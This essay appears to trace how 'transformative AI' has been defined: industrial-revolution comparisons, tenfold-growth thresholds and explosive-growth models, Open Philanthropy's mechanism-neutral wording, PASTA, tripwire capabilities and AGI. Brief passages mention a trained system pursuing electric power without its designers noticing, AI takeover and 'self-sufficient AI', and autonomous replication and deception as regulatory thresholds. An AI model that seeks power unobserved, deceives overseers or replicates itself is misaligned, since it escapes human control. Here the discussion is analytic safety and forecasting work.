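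Historians also disagree about what kind of event the industrial revolution was. Clark treats it as a break in growth. Joel Mokyr emphasizes knowledge, arguing that the European Enlightenment encouraged people to apply science to production and to keep improving on each other's inventions. Deirdre McCloskey emphasizes a change in attitudes that gave merchants and inventors new dignity. She ranks the result as the most important event since the domestication of plants and animals, "perhaps the most important since the invention of language."

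Others start from energy. In Robert Allen's account, as the blog Bayesian Investor summarizes it, British wages were high compared with the cost of energy, so it paid to replace workers with coal-burning machines. E. A. Wrigley goes further and treats the change of energy source as central. Before coal, people got their heat and power from wood, crops and animals, so the amount of land limited the economy. Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, likewise argues that every definition of prosperity seems ultimately to depend on energy. But Crawford (2022) objects that too much discussion of the industrial revolution concentrates on steam and coal, when the revolution was part of broader trends that began earlier and lasted longer.

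A list of inventions is the weakest of these candidates. Heron of Alexandria described working steam engines in antiquity, but no industrial revolution followed. Historians broadly agree that the Industrial Revolution required several factors together, though they disagree on which ones.

To use the industrial revolution as a yardstick, a forecaster needs to know what it consisted of, though not what caused it. If it was a new way of producing useful knowledge, AI could match it by changing how science works, perhaps well before economic growth sped up. If it was an acceleration in economic growth, changes to science would not count until they raised output. If it was an escape from the limits of land, AI would have to remove a limit of similar importance. Davidson suggests the supply of human workers, which may be holding back growth now as a fixed supply of land may have done in ancient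 times. AI that could replace those workers would remove that limit.

### The agricultural revolution as a yardstick

Muehlhauser left the agricultural revolution off his charts because most of it happened before recorded history. If the data existed, its curve would look very different from the industrial revolution's. *Archaeological assessment reveals Earth's early transformation through land use* (ArchaeoGLOBE Project, 2019) combined the knowledge of more than 250 archaeologists and found that hunter-gatherers, farmers and herders had largely transformed the planet by 3,000 years ago. That was earlier than many Earth scientists had assumed, but about seven thousand years after farming began. It was also more than one event. In his comments on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman singled out radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions.

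Farming mostly raised the number of people rather than their incomes, because more food generally led to more children, who then had to share it. In De Long's table, world population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 50 million in 1000 BCE, while average income rose from $93 to $127. Even that small rise is doubtful, since he inferred it from the population figures. In an alternative column, he held income constant until 1500.

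The rise of agriculture may have left ordinary people worse off. Karnofsky guessed on Cold Takes that quality of life fell noticeably, partly because more people probably came to live under intense hierarchy and even slavery. He held this view loosely, and might conclude that health was improving if he came to trust the very low estimates of life expectancy before farming. Skeletons of early farmers in many places show signs of poorer nutrition and more disease than those of earlier foragers, but bones are an imperfect record of how people lived.

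Measured by the proportional increase in the rate of economic growth, the agricultural revolution was larger than the industrial revolution. De Long's figures imply that the world economy grew by about 0.001% a year in the fifteen thousand years before 10,000 BCE and by about 0.03% a year in the nine thousand years after. The growth rate therefore rose about 25-fold, compared with tenfold between 1400 and the early 1900s. These numbers are little better than guesses, but they show why the agricultural revolution can be compared with the industrial revolution even though it was too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime.

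The agricultural and industrial revolutions both permanently changed how most people made a living. The industrial revolution was at least thirty times faster, and it eventually made most people much richer, which the agricultural revolution probably did not. Because AI has to match only one of them, a transition could qualify even if it left the average person no better off or took thousands of years, although nobody who forecasts transformative AI has such a slow transition in mind. Definitions that mention only the industrial revolution avoid this problem, but they also leave out the better precedent for a large change that does not benefit most people.

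### Whether the computer age already qualifies

In an online discussion of Karnofsky's forecasts, a critic argued that the world may already have gone through a change comparable to the industrial revolution. The world economy grew almost threefold during the industrial revolution, which the critic dated from 1760 to 1840, and about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, an equally long period. In the later period, the Soviet Union also fell, China rose, and countries founded the United Nations and the European Union. The critic asked why the software of the computer age should not count as equal to transformative AI, or even as an early case of it.

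De Long's table has the figures needed to check the arithmetic. It has no entries for 1760 and 1840, but assuming steady growth between the neighboring dates gives close enough estimates. The table ends in 2000, but Roodman estimated that output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which extends the comparison almost to the critic's end date.

| Period | Growth of world output, with De Long's adjustment for new goods | Without the adjustment |
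|---|---|---|
| 1760–1840 | 2.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 1750–1850 | 2.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 1940–2000 | 13.7-fold | 9.0-fold |
| 1940–2019 | about 27-fold | about 18-fold |

The critic's threefold figure is too high for 1760 to 1840 and fits the full century from 1750 to 1850 better. The thirtyfold figure is close if the adjustment for new goods is right, but otherwise much too high. The definition still fails with these corrections, because the later period had roughly ten times as much growth as the earlier one in either version of the series.

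Matching the industrial revolution's total growth is too low a threshold to pick out exceptional events. The computer age passes it easily, and so would almost anything else. At the pace of 2000 to 2019, the world economy grows 2.3-fold in about 23 years, so an ordinary generation now matches the industrial revolution without any help from AI.

The critic's comparison is unfair because it sets the first decades of the industrial revolution against a period in which its effects were spreading to billions of people. In 1840 the industrial revolution had barely begun for most of the world, and average world income, without the adjustment for new goods, was only about 15% higher than in 1760. If its effects are counted from 1760 to 2000, they amount to growth of about 75-fold without the adjustment and 300-fold with it, which is more than the computer age produced. But that total includes most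 of the computer age's own growth, so this comparison is no fairer. Comparing the two by total growth requires first deciding when the industrial revolution ended.

The change in the growth rate is a better measure because a large starting economy does not inflate it. World output grew by about 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1750. Without the adjustment, it grew by about 1.8% a year from 1900 to 1940 and 3.7% from 1940 to 2000. The rate rose between three- and fourfold as industry spread, then only doubled in the computer age. About half of the later increase came from faster population growth, which had little to do with software. Some of the rest came from poorer countries adopting technology that richer ones already had.

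Growth hardly accelerated in the richest countries. Davidson reports that income per person at the technological frontier, which economists usually represent by the United States, has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Computers may have kept that rate from falling, but they did not raise it as the industrial revolution had. Roodman also found that world growth since 1990 had been slower than his formula predicted from earlier history. Measured by growth, the computer age was not transformative, and AI that merely kept growth at 2% would not be either, however much people came to depend on it.

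The last possibility is to compare ways of life, which is closest to what Karnofsky meant when he wrote that the two revolutions had changed the nature of civilization. No data series measures this directly. An American city dweller of 1940 already had electric light, a telephone and a job that had nothing to do with farming, and would probably find the present easier to understand than a villager of 1760 would have found 1940. For a farming family in China or India, the decades since 1940 may have brought the largest change in thousands of years. But much of that change was the industrial revolution reaching them, through factories, fertilizer, electricity and the move to cities. The critic acknowledged that software was only one of several causes of recent growth. Counting software as transformative on these grounds would mean crediting it with changes that began in many countries before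 they had computers.

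## The definition restated as tenfold faster economic growth

To estimate when transformative AI might arrive, Cotra (2020) needed a more exact target than a comparison with the industrial revolution. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* defines transformative AI by growth, as software that would bring about "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy" if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The world economy was growing at 2–3% a year, so the threshold was roughly 20–30%. In a podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), she described the same target as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

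Cotra called the 30% figure an arbitrary cutoff when answering a reader's question, and she conceded in a footnote to the definition that AI could be transformative without GDP growing in this way.

In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) defined explosive growth as gross world product growth of 30% a year. He was checking whether Cotra's forecast was believable. If economists had strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, they could rule out transformative AI, as Cotra defines it, this century.

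### What tenfold means

An economy that grows at a steady annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 1.1 times |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |

"Tenfold" is slightly loose because growth compounds. One year of 30% growth expands an economy as much as about nine years of 3% growth, and matching ten years would take 34%. A year of 20% growth matches only about six.

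To convey the pace, Davidson imagined familiar changes happening ten times faster. Britain and the United States electrified their factories and homes between 1880 and 1950, which would have taken seven years at that speed. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000 and allowed 30 minutes of talk. By 2021, around 3.5 billion people used smartphones, a change that would have taken four years instead of 38.

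Cotra's wording sets no minimum duration. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) counts a single year if GWP exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, a condition that excludes mere recovery from a collapse. But one such year adds less than a decade's worth of ordinary growth, so the growth would have to last longer to amount to the kind of transition Karnofsky had in mind.

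Cotra assumes profitable use, so even a system that every government banned could be transformative if using it would make the economy grow fast enough. Davidson's paraphrase, AI that "drives" GWP to grow at 20–30%, requires the growth to happen. The two numerical versions therefore differ over ability and effect, as Karnofsky's two definitions do.

### The feedback loop

Growth of 30% a year has no close precedent. The nearest one Erdil and Besiroglu offer is China's catch-up with richer countries, when its growth stayed around 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%. The argument that AI could raise growth across the whole world well above these rates starts from an explanation of why growth accelerated before 1900.

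Davidson illustrates the explanation with an example. Suppose every hundred new ideas, such as better farming techniques, allow a population to double. A small, poor population might need 3,000 years to come up with the first hundred. Twice as many people are then coming up with ideas, so the next hundred might take 1,000 years and the hundred after that 300. Ideas raise output, which raises population, and a larger population has more ideas.

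Around 1880, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they became wealthier, a change known as the demographic transition. New ideas then made people richer instead of more numerous, which broke the loop. Growth in income per person in the leading economies has been roughly constant since about 1900, as this theory predicts.

AI could restore the loop. If AI systems had ideas as good as people's, they could design better chips and more efficient software, and the wealth they created would pay for more computers. Those computers could run more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Davidson thinks this would require AI to replace people in most jobs, including advanced research, starting businesses and running factories.

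The historical evidence for the loop is suggestive but limited. The economist Michael Kremer compared five isolated regions and found that their order by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matched their order by technology in 1500. Chance would produce a perfect match once in 120 tries, but five regions are a tiny sample. Most papers on long-run growth instead emphasize a one-time change in production methods around the industrial revolution, such as a move to methods that needed less land. If that account is right, there may be no loop for AI to restore. Roodman's finding that the 19th century broke with the earlier trend gives that account some support.

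A separate argument relies on models of modern growth rather than ancient data. Davidson imagines handing out a billion new laptops to the workers who would benefit most. Output rises, but after ten billion laptops, another billion makes little difference because there are too few people to use them. If AI systems could do any work a person can do with a laptop, the shortage of workers would disappear, and people could keep investing in more laptops and AI systems together.

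Erdil and Besiroglu put this into an equation, *Y* = *AK*^β, where *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, and *K* is the stock of capital, which now includes AI workers. If β is 1, doubling capital doubles output even with no new technology. Research also raises output, but with diminishing returns. Estimates for the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues imply that doubling research effort eventually multiplies technology by about 2^0.32, a gain of 25%. Doubling both capital and research effort therefore multiplies output by 2^(β + 0.32), or about 2.5 if β is 1. When β is above 0.68, output more than doubles, the extra output pays for more inputs, and growth accelerates.

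Other economists expect much the same. Using US data from 1968 to 2019, *Hardware and software* (2024) forecasts that full automation would make growth roughly ten times faster. *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes labor as the main bottleneck that intelligent machines would remove. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all these models assume that machines can replace nearly all human labor.

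Taken literally, models of accelerating growth also imply infinite output at a definite date. According to Open Philanthropy, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a line in 1960 to world population since the birth of Jesus and projected, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half. A feedback loop can operate for thousands of years and then stop because one link fails, so these models are better evidence that growth would speed up than of how far the acceleration would go.

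Growth might even become explosive without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough to build. Erdil and Besiroglu used an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and calculated that hardware to match it cost about $15,000. In their model, an economy that invests a fifth of its output in AI workers and other capital would then grow by 30% a year. Western countries have often invested that share of their output. But a higher estimate of 10^16 operations would raise the cost tenfold, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, which lowers the hardware cost. But the calculation leaves out robots, and a single industrial welding robot costs around $100,000.

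### Where the argument could fail

The main dispute is over how much the tasks that AI cannot do would limit growth. Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest of the economy "weak links", and they could keep growth low even after AI had taken over most work.

Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis shows how the disagreement depends on *f*, the share of tasks that AI cannot do, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is close to zero, the economy needs tasks in nearly fixed proportions. If AI supplies the other tasks in almost unlimited amounts, and people and equipment move to the tasks that remain, output rises by a factor of (1/*f*)^(1/(1−σ)).

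With a tenth of tasks remaining and σ at 0.5, output rises 100-fold. With a quarter remaining and σ at one third, it rises eightfold, which Erdil and Besiroglu regard as a pessimistic case. They think this would still produce explosive growth if it happened in less than a decade, but it would have to happen within about eight years for growth to average 30% a year. Over 20 years, growth would average 11% a year.

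Jones's illustrative gain of 19% from automating all cognitive labor fits the same framework, assuming that half of the tasks remain unautomated, σ is 0.2, and no people or equipment move to the remaining tasks. If they do move, output rises 2.4-fold, or fourfold if σ is also 0.5. The disagreement is therefore largely about how flexible the economy would be. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates that σ is between 0.45 and 0.87, but those estimates measure how easily capital replaces labor in the United States. A firm may be able to replace a worker with a machine but still need the task done, so the relevant σ could be lower.

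Slow automation might not keep growth slow forever. If AI took over another 1% of today's tasks each year, growth would be modest at first and extremely fast near the end, as the last bottlenecks disappeared. The modest phase could last decades. In Jones and Tonetti's 2026 model, output is only 19% higher by 2060. The later acceleration would also require AI to eventually do the last tasks. Humans may keep some of them because unreliable AI needs supervision, or because customers want a person. Chess programs have long been better than any human, but people still pay to watch human champions. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that 5–10% of tasks are like this.

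Another objection is that research keeps getting harder. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* emphasizes Bloom and colleagues' finding that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep income per person growing at the same rate. By the same relationship, growth ten times as fast would require research effort to double about every 16 months. No human workforce could expand that fast, but a workforce of AI researchers might if people could build chips and power plants quickly enough.

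Erdil and Besiroglu's result already accounts for this difficulty, because their figure of 0.32 comes from the same research by Bloom and colleagues. If the returns to research were half as large, growth would still accelerate as long as β exceeded 0.84. The objection succeeds only if research becomes much harder than it has been, or if other shortages lower β at the same time.

Such shortages are plausible. Davidson thinks one of the strongest objections is that people may be unable to speed up the extraction of raw materials, or experiments that take time. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people have built on only about 1.5% of habitable land and use around a thousandth of the solar energy that reaches Earth. On their figures, the economy has room to grow at least 100-fold, which would take about 18 years at 30% a year. But this shows only how large the economy could become, not whether people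 and machines could build mines, factories and power lines at the necessary pace. The best evidence available on that pace is China's 15%.

Governments might also prevent explosive growth by restricting AI training, barring AI from hospitals and courts, or limiting the data it can learn from. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold worldwide for decades, given the economic and military rewards for breaking them. They cite England, which tried to keep its industrial technology by banning skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers defeated the bans, and the government had repealed them by the 1840s. This is good evidence that a country cannot keep a profitable technology to itself, but it is little help in judging whether many countries would restrict the technology at home, as they have with nuclear power.

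Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. Davidson, who also allows for the chance that such AI never arrives, gives explosive growth by 2100 a probability of at least 10%, with an unstable central estimate of about 25%. He considers stagnation more likely, at about 40%. Open Philanthropy employed Davidson and supported Erdil and Besiroglu's work, so the two estimates don't represent opposite sides of the debate.

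In the most thorough survey of economic forecasts that Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the organizers did not mention advanced AI, and the experts rated their own expertise at only six out of ten on average. The survey is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if AI could replace human workers. The arguments make explosive growth plausible enough to be worth forecasting, but they don't show that AI that revolutionized society would have to produce it.

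### Growth as a test of transformation

Statisticians already estimate gross world product, so the growth definition is much easier to apply than a comparison with the industrial revolution. Cotra's wording reduces this advantage because it concerns what would happen if people used the software wherever it was profitable. If they don't, statistics can't show how much growth they missed. And if growth does speed up, someone still has to work out how much of the increase the software caused.

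The definition also leaves out slow transformations. The critic who compared the computer age with the industrial revolution asked readers to imagine world growth falling to 1% a year while AI, over 150 years, produces a civilization with different values that nobody can easily change. The economy would end up about 4.4 times as large, which is more than it grew between 1760 and 1840, yet the AI would fail the growth test by a wide margin. In reply, Karnofsky pointed to Cotra's footnote. This is a fair defense of the underlying idea, but it means the growth figure cannot be a necessary condition for transformative AI.

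AI that raised growth to only 10% a year would also not be transformative by Cotra's definition. Growth at that rate would still make the world economy more than 100 times larger in 50 years, which would be one of the most dramatic changes in history. Cotra expects growth to pass through about 10% on its way to 30%.

The industrial revolution was much slower than the test requires, since the last tenfold rise in the world's growth rate took about five centuries. Cotra told Filan that a qualifying system, if introduced into the world of 2021, would double the economy within a couple of years. At 30% growth a year, the world economy would grow about 75-fold in less than 17 years, which matches its growth from 1760 to 2000 without De Long's adjustment for new goods. A funder has good reason to worry about a change that leaves so little time to react. But Karnofsky's definition doesn't require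 speed, so the growth definition is stricter than the idea it was meant to express.

GDP is also an imperfect measure of what AI does for people. The national accounts do not consistently record services whose price does not reflect their production cost, such as free chatbots, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity*. *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI* estimates the missing amount by treating free content as a barter between companies and users. Including it raises annual US growth by 0.09 percentage points between 1995 and 2022, and by 0.22 points between 2022 and 2025. The omission would have to be more than 100 times larger than the 2022–2025 figure to hide a rise in annual growth from 3% to 30%.

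The way statisticians add up different goods could hide more of AI's impact. The economist Phil Trammell said in an interview with the research group Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity". To calculate growth, statisticians weight the increase in each good by its share of spending. Suppose AI services make up 5% of spending and people receive twice as much of them every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Measured growth is then only about 8%. If the price of AI services falls faster than their use rises, their share of spending shrinks and they count for even less the next year. People could get vastly more of some things while GWP growth stayed far below Cotra's threshold, because they still spent most of their money on housing, energy or human company.

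Automation could even reduce GDP for a time. *AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a simplified model in which automation lowers wages and people respond by working less. In the model, output falls and recovers only once machines have fully replaced workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu think measurement errors are unlikely to hide explosive growth, since statistical agencies in a fast-growing economy would have larger budgets and better technology. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of free services, which agencies can learn to count, but it is less convincing about spending shares, which would be low even if agencies measured everything correctly. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that human preferences could hold back GWP while energy use, chip production or military strength grew explosively. A forecaster who looked only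 at GWP would miss that kind of transformation.

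## Why the definition names no mechanism

Karnofsky's 2016 definition specifies how much the world has to change, but not what kind of software has to change it. Open Philanthropy left the software out on purpose, for reasons its staff never set out in one place. A funder cares about the size of the effect. AI could have an effect of that size in several ways, and nobody knows which will come first. A definition that named one way would exclude the others and draw the funder into disputes about minds and program design that have no bearing on the effect.

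### How well the argument holds up

Karnofsky preferred to classify AI by its potential impact "while putting aside many debates that don't relate to this". That starting point is hard to dispute for an organization that ranks causes by importance, but importance was only one of Open Philanthropy's three criteria. Whether a grant can do any good depends a great deal on what the AI is like, who builds it and how it might fail. The argument therefore gives a better reason to set these details aside when choosing a cause than when working on it.

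The claim that there are several routes was partly an admission of ignorance. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 account of its AI governance grants, Muehlhauser wrote that the term was not tied to any particular AI architecture or "suite of capabilities". He considered it an open empirical question which architectures or capabilities would have such an extreme impact, and Open Philanthropy funded research to help answer it. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so a definition based on the architectures of 2016 would soon have been outdated.

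Muehlhauser also gave an example of how limited a transformative AI system might be. If the United States and Russia used a few narrow AI systems to automate key parts of nuclear command and control, and this was the main cause of an unintended large-scale nuclear war, those systems would have had an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. He hoped this was very unlikely. A definition that is neutral about mechanism must include such software, even if that seems odd. Mechanism could still affect Open Philanthropy's priorities. Muehlhauser added in a footnote that it might not focus on this kind of risk, for example because philanthropic money might do little to reduce it.

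Even a definition that lists several mechanisms joined by "or", as Karnofsky's detailed definition does, could exclude something important, because it covers only the routes its author has thought of. In 2016 nobody had good grounds for thinking that such a list was complete.

Cotra told Filan in their 2021 interview that people used to respond to talk of advanced AI with questions such as "what if it can't love?" Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid debating whether the change would come from a single unified program or from many systems spread across the economy, as in the industrial revolution. An AI system could presumably transform the economy without being able to love. But a neutral definition only postpones the debate about one program or many, because the answer affects who would need to oversee the change.

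### The problem of concreteness

Early in the interview, Filan raised the main drawback of naming no mechanism. Because the definition is about impact, it fits almost any kind of program, which he thought "might be a problem for concreteness or knowing what you're doing". An engineer cannot design a safeguard for an unspecified system, and a tester has nothing to measure. The impact depends on politics and economics as well as software, so a researcher who knows only the definition does not know which trends to watch.

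Cotra accepted that the definition's abstractness was a drawback, but defended the definition as a way for Open Philanthropy to communicate what it cared about. When her colleagues planned strategy, they usually pictured a more specific case, in which one deep learning model, or a cluster of models with similar designs, automated enough tasks to speed up growth tenfold. For her forecast, she narrowed this to a single "transformative model". Her reply explains how Open Philanthropy could work with such an abstract term, but it is less help to outsiders who adopted the term, because the more concrete pictures were mostly internal.

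How much detail a funder needs also depends on how soon it expects the event. Cotra said that if transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years, Open Philanthropy could make "more opinionated" grants, since it would have a good chance of knowing which institutions would build the AI and which architectures they would use. If the only plausible story put it 40 to 80 years away, she would favor slower work, such as reaching high school students or people whose children might become AI researchers. A neutral definition suits such distant planning. By 2026, Cotra was arguing in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that a milestone needs a more precise definition the closer it seems. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

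Open Philanthropy also could not decide which grants to make from the size of the effect alone. In 2020 Muehlhauser was unsure whether tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risks or increase them by favoring countries with lower safety standards. He used a simple calculation to show how much a risk of harm lowers a grant's expected value. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 40 units. An added 20% chance of 100 units of harm reduces that to 20. Knowing more about the AI in question would probably remove some doubts about whether a grant would help or harm, but not all of them.

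People who use the term for planning therefore tend to add a mechanism. Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* adopts transformative AI as a milestone because it emphasizes AI's effects on society, but then names "competent" AGI as a likely way to reach it and the automation of tasks as an indicator. Open Philanthropy switched to a definition by ability when it wanted outsiders to challenge its views. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 in prizes for essays on how likely AGI was by January 1, 2043, or on how likely humanity was to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI if AGI arrived by 2070. The announcement defined AGI as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less.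 In a footnote, Open Philanthropy explained that its real interest was the existential threat from advanced AI and that it also welcomed essays about transformative AI.

### PASTA

Karnofsky himself developed the most detailed replacement, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement" (PASTA), in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). The term covers any AI system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

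He sketched how people might build it with machine learning. In the crudest version, an AI would learn by trial and error, as if playing a game. Its moves would include reading papers and designing experiments, and human judges would score how much it was advancing science. Karnofsky thought this would be wildly impractical and expected developers to divide up the work:

- They would train separate AIs for separate roles, such as writing papers or critiquing blueprints, using examples of people doing these jobs well.
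- They would train other AIs as judges, perhaps one to recognize original ideas and one to find errors, and use their verdicts to train an AI that writes original, correct papers.
- They would add "manager" AIs to assign and oversee the work.
- Some AIs would first learn general skills, such as how to learn from a textbook, and could then pick up a specialty from far fewer examples.

He expected companies to develop many of the systems as separate products, rather than a single project to do all this. Eventually some set of them would be able to do everything in research that used to require a person, and that could restart the feedback loop behind explosive growth.

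Karnofsky partly wanted to get rid of the "unnecessary baggage" in debates about AGI, since he thought something narrower could make this the most important century in history. PASTA also gave him a reason to expect a large effect, a more definite event to forecast, and a way to think about what could go wrong. For example, a system might receive a positive signal in training whenever it gained control of more electric power, because advancing technology often has that result. It might then pursue electricity for its own sake, and its designers might not notice until it was powerful. The 2016 definition doesn't support that conclusion, because it also covers software that has no training process or goals. But PASTA leaves out other routes to transformative AI, including Muehlhauser's nuclear example. Karnofsky presented PASTA as one kind of AI that could be transformative and kept the broader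 term.

The critic who compared the computer age with the industrial revolution objected that PASTA's definition does not specify how large the speed-up has to be. Automation of science could also be gradual. Computers already do calculations, simulations and illustrations that scientists once did by hand, and a scientist from the past might think machines had taken over most of the work. Going from 90% to 99% automation could take years, with growth continuing at a familiar rate.

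Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for bottlenecks gives a rough idea of how much timing matters. If no research task can make up for another, the formula implies ten times as much research at 90% automation and 100 times as much at 99%. If going from 90% to 99% takes 30 years, research grows by about 8% a year. Bloom and colleagues' finding implies that American research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year just to keep incomes growing at a constant rate, so 8% would raise income growth from 2% a year to only about 3%. If the same step took five years, research would grow by 58% a year, enough to support income growth more than eight times as fast as today's, though so short a burst might not show up in incomes immediately. The critic is therefore right that automating nearly all of science need not cause an explosion.

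Karnofsky conceded much of this. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called the reliance on full automation the weakest point of his argument. If AI could do only 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, such as running experiments or getting regulatory clearance, could leave growth far lower. Even with full automation, progress might have to wait for experiments to finish. He replied that AI would not need to automate the whole economy, and that it might be enough to automate the development of better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers in space. This list of tasks is shorter but still includes some of the slowest ones, such as testing the robots and digging the mines. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had not shown AI could avoid such bottlenecks.

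Cotra's 2026 scale is more exact about the degree of automation. A sector reaches what she calls adequacy when its machines can make any progress without people. Farm machinery falls short because yields would collapse without the machines but fall to zero without farmers. A sector reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would speed it up. These thresholds concern how much people still contribute, so they do not determine how fast science moves. Her claim about speed is a separate prediction that, at parity in AI research, AI will do the work of millions of researchers instead of today's thousands, which she thinks would massively accelerate progress.

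### Safety requirements and law

In writing about safety commitments, Karnofsky (2024) defined the relevant AI by what it could do. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* discusses developers' promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if necessary. It proposes six capabilities that could trigger such a promise, each meant to be specific enough to guide the design of a very hard test. One is the ability to talk someone without expertise through making and using a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. To test for this, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task that is just as difficult.

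Another of the six triggers was the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate research on AI itself. Karnofsky left out research in other fields because he considered AI research a good proxy or early warning for it. A company could test for this trigger, which is in effect one part of PASTA, years before anyone knew whether the AI would transform the world.

Karnofsky still considered the size of the effect when choosing the capabilities. He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. But a developer who waited for the damage before adding safeguards would add them too late.

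Laws have the same problem with timing. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025) criticized proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. She argued that a rule based on an outcome can't be applied until the harm has happened, and extinction would leave no one to enforce it. A law based on an economic transition could still be enforced afterward, but it would take effect only after the change it was supposed to govern. Hernandez preferred the approach of nuclear agreements, citing thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. These thresholds are actually guidelines for inspections and export controls, and no treaty bans that amount of plutonium. For AI, she suggested capabilities such as autonomous replication and systematic deception, though only as illustrations.

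Policymakers may need milestones well short of transformation. In January 2026, Cotra proposed "self-sufficient AI" in Planned Obsolescence, meaning a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. She chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would doom themselves. But in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she called it a fairly late milestone and expected weaker ones, such as those based on how many people a given population of AIs needs to sustain it, to be more directly relevant to policy.

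Precise thresholds have a weakness too, because companies can design around them. Hernandez expected policymakers to fall back on whatever is easiest to measure, probably the computing power used in training, and lawyers to find the loopholes. A list of capabilities can also miss the route that turns out to matter, which was the original reason for leaving the mechanism out. Karnofsky's 2024 approach is a sensible compromise. Regulators can use the scale of the possible effects to decide which capabilities to list, base the rules on those capabilities, and add to the list when someone identifies a new route.

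## Transformative AI and artificial general intelligence as separate milestones

Rules based on capabilities work only if capabilities are a fair guide to impact. The capability people discuss most is generality. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, whereas transformative AI, under the conceptual definition, must actually have changed civilization. Many people treat the two as the same event, but AI could meet both definitions, only one, or neither.

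| | AGI exists | AGI does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **A transition on the scale of the industrial revolution** | People put AI that can do any intellectual work to use everywhere, and it remakes the economy | Narrower systems speed up science or industry enough to remake civilization |
| **No such transition** | People build AGI but ban it, cannot afford to run it, or are slow to find uses for it | The AI of 2016, which could recognize images and play Go |

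Under the detailed definition, almost any AGI would count as transformative, because AGI that costs no more than human workers meets the labor description by ability alone. Comparing the two milestones is therefore only interesting under the conceptual definition, which Karnofsky expected AGI to "likely (though not definitely)" satisfy too. All four combinations of AGI and a transition, with either present or absent, are logically possible, but a forecaster also needs to know whether the world could plausibly have one without the other, and for how long.

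### Transformation without generality

Karnofsky's best-known example, AI that reads papers and designs experiments, is less narrow than it sounds. To do this across many sciences, a system would need language, mathematics, causal reasoning and planning, and it would probably also be good at law or management. His other scientific example is AI that speeds up one highly important area of science but is limited elsewhere. This is a safer case of transformative AI without general intelligence, though the whole transition would then have to come from that one area.

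In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a route that involves many systems. He proposed looking at what AI developers produce, namely systems that perform tasks, or services, and objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives a simple model of the idea. One service supplies a picture of the world, another makes plans and a third makes decisions, each passing its output to the next. Each service has limited resources and a short-term goal, but together they can be very competent.

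Drexler's slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), explain how such services could become transformative. Research and development is a set of tasks, so developers can automate it piece by piece. Automating AI research improves the technology used to automate the rest, and the range of services grows until it is comprehensive.

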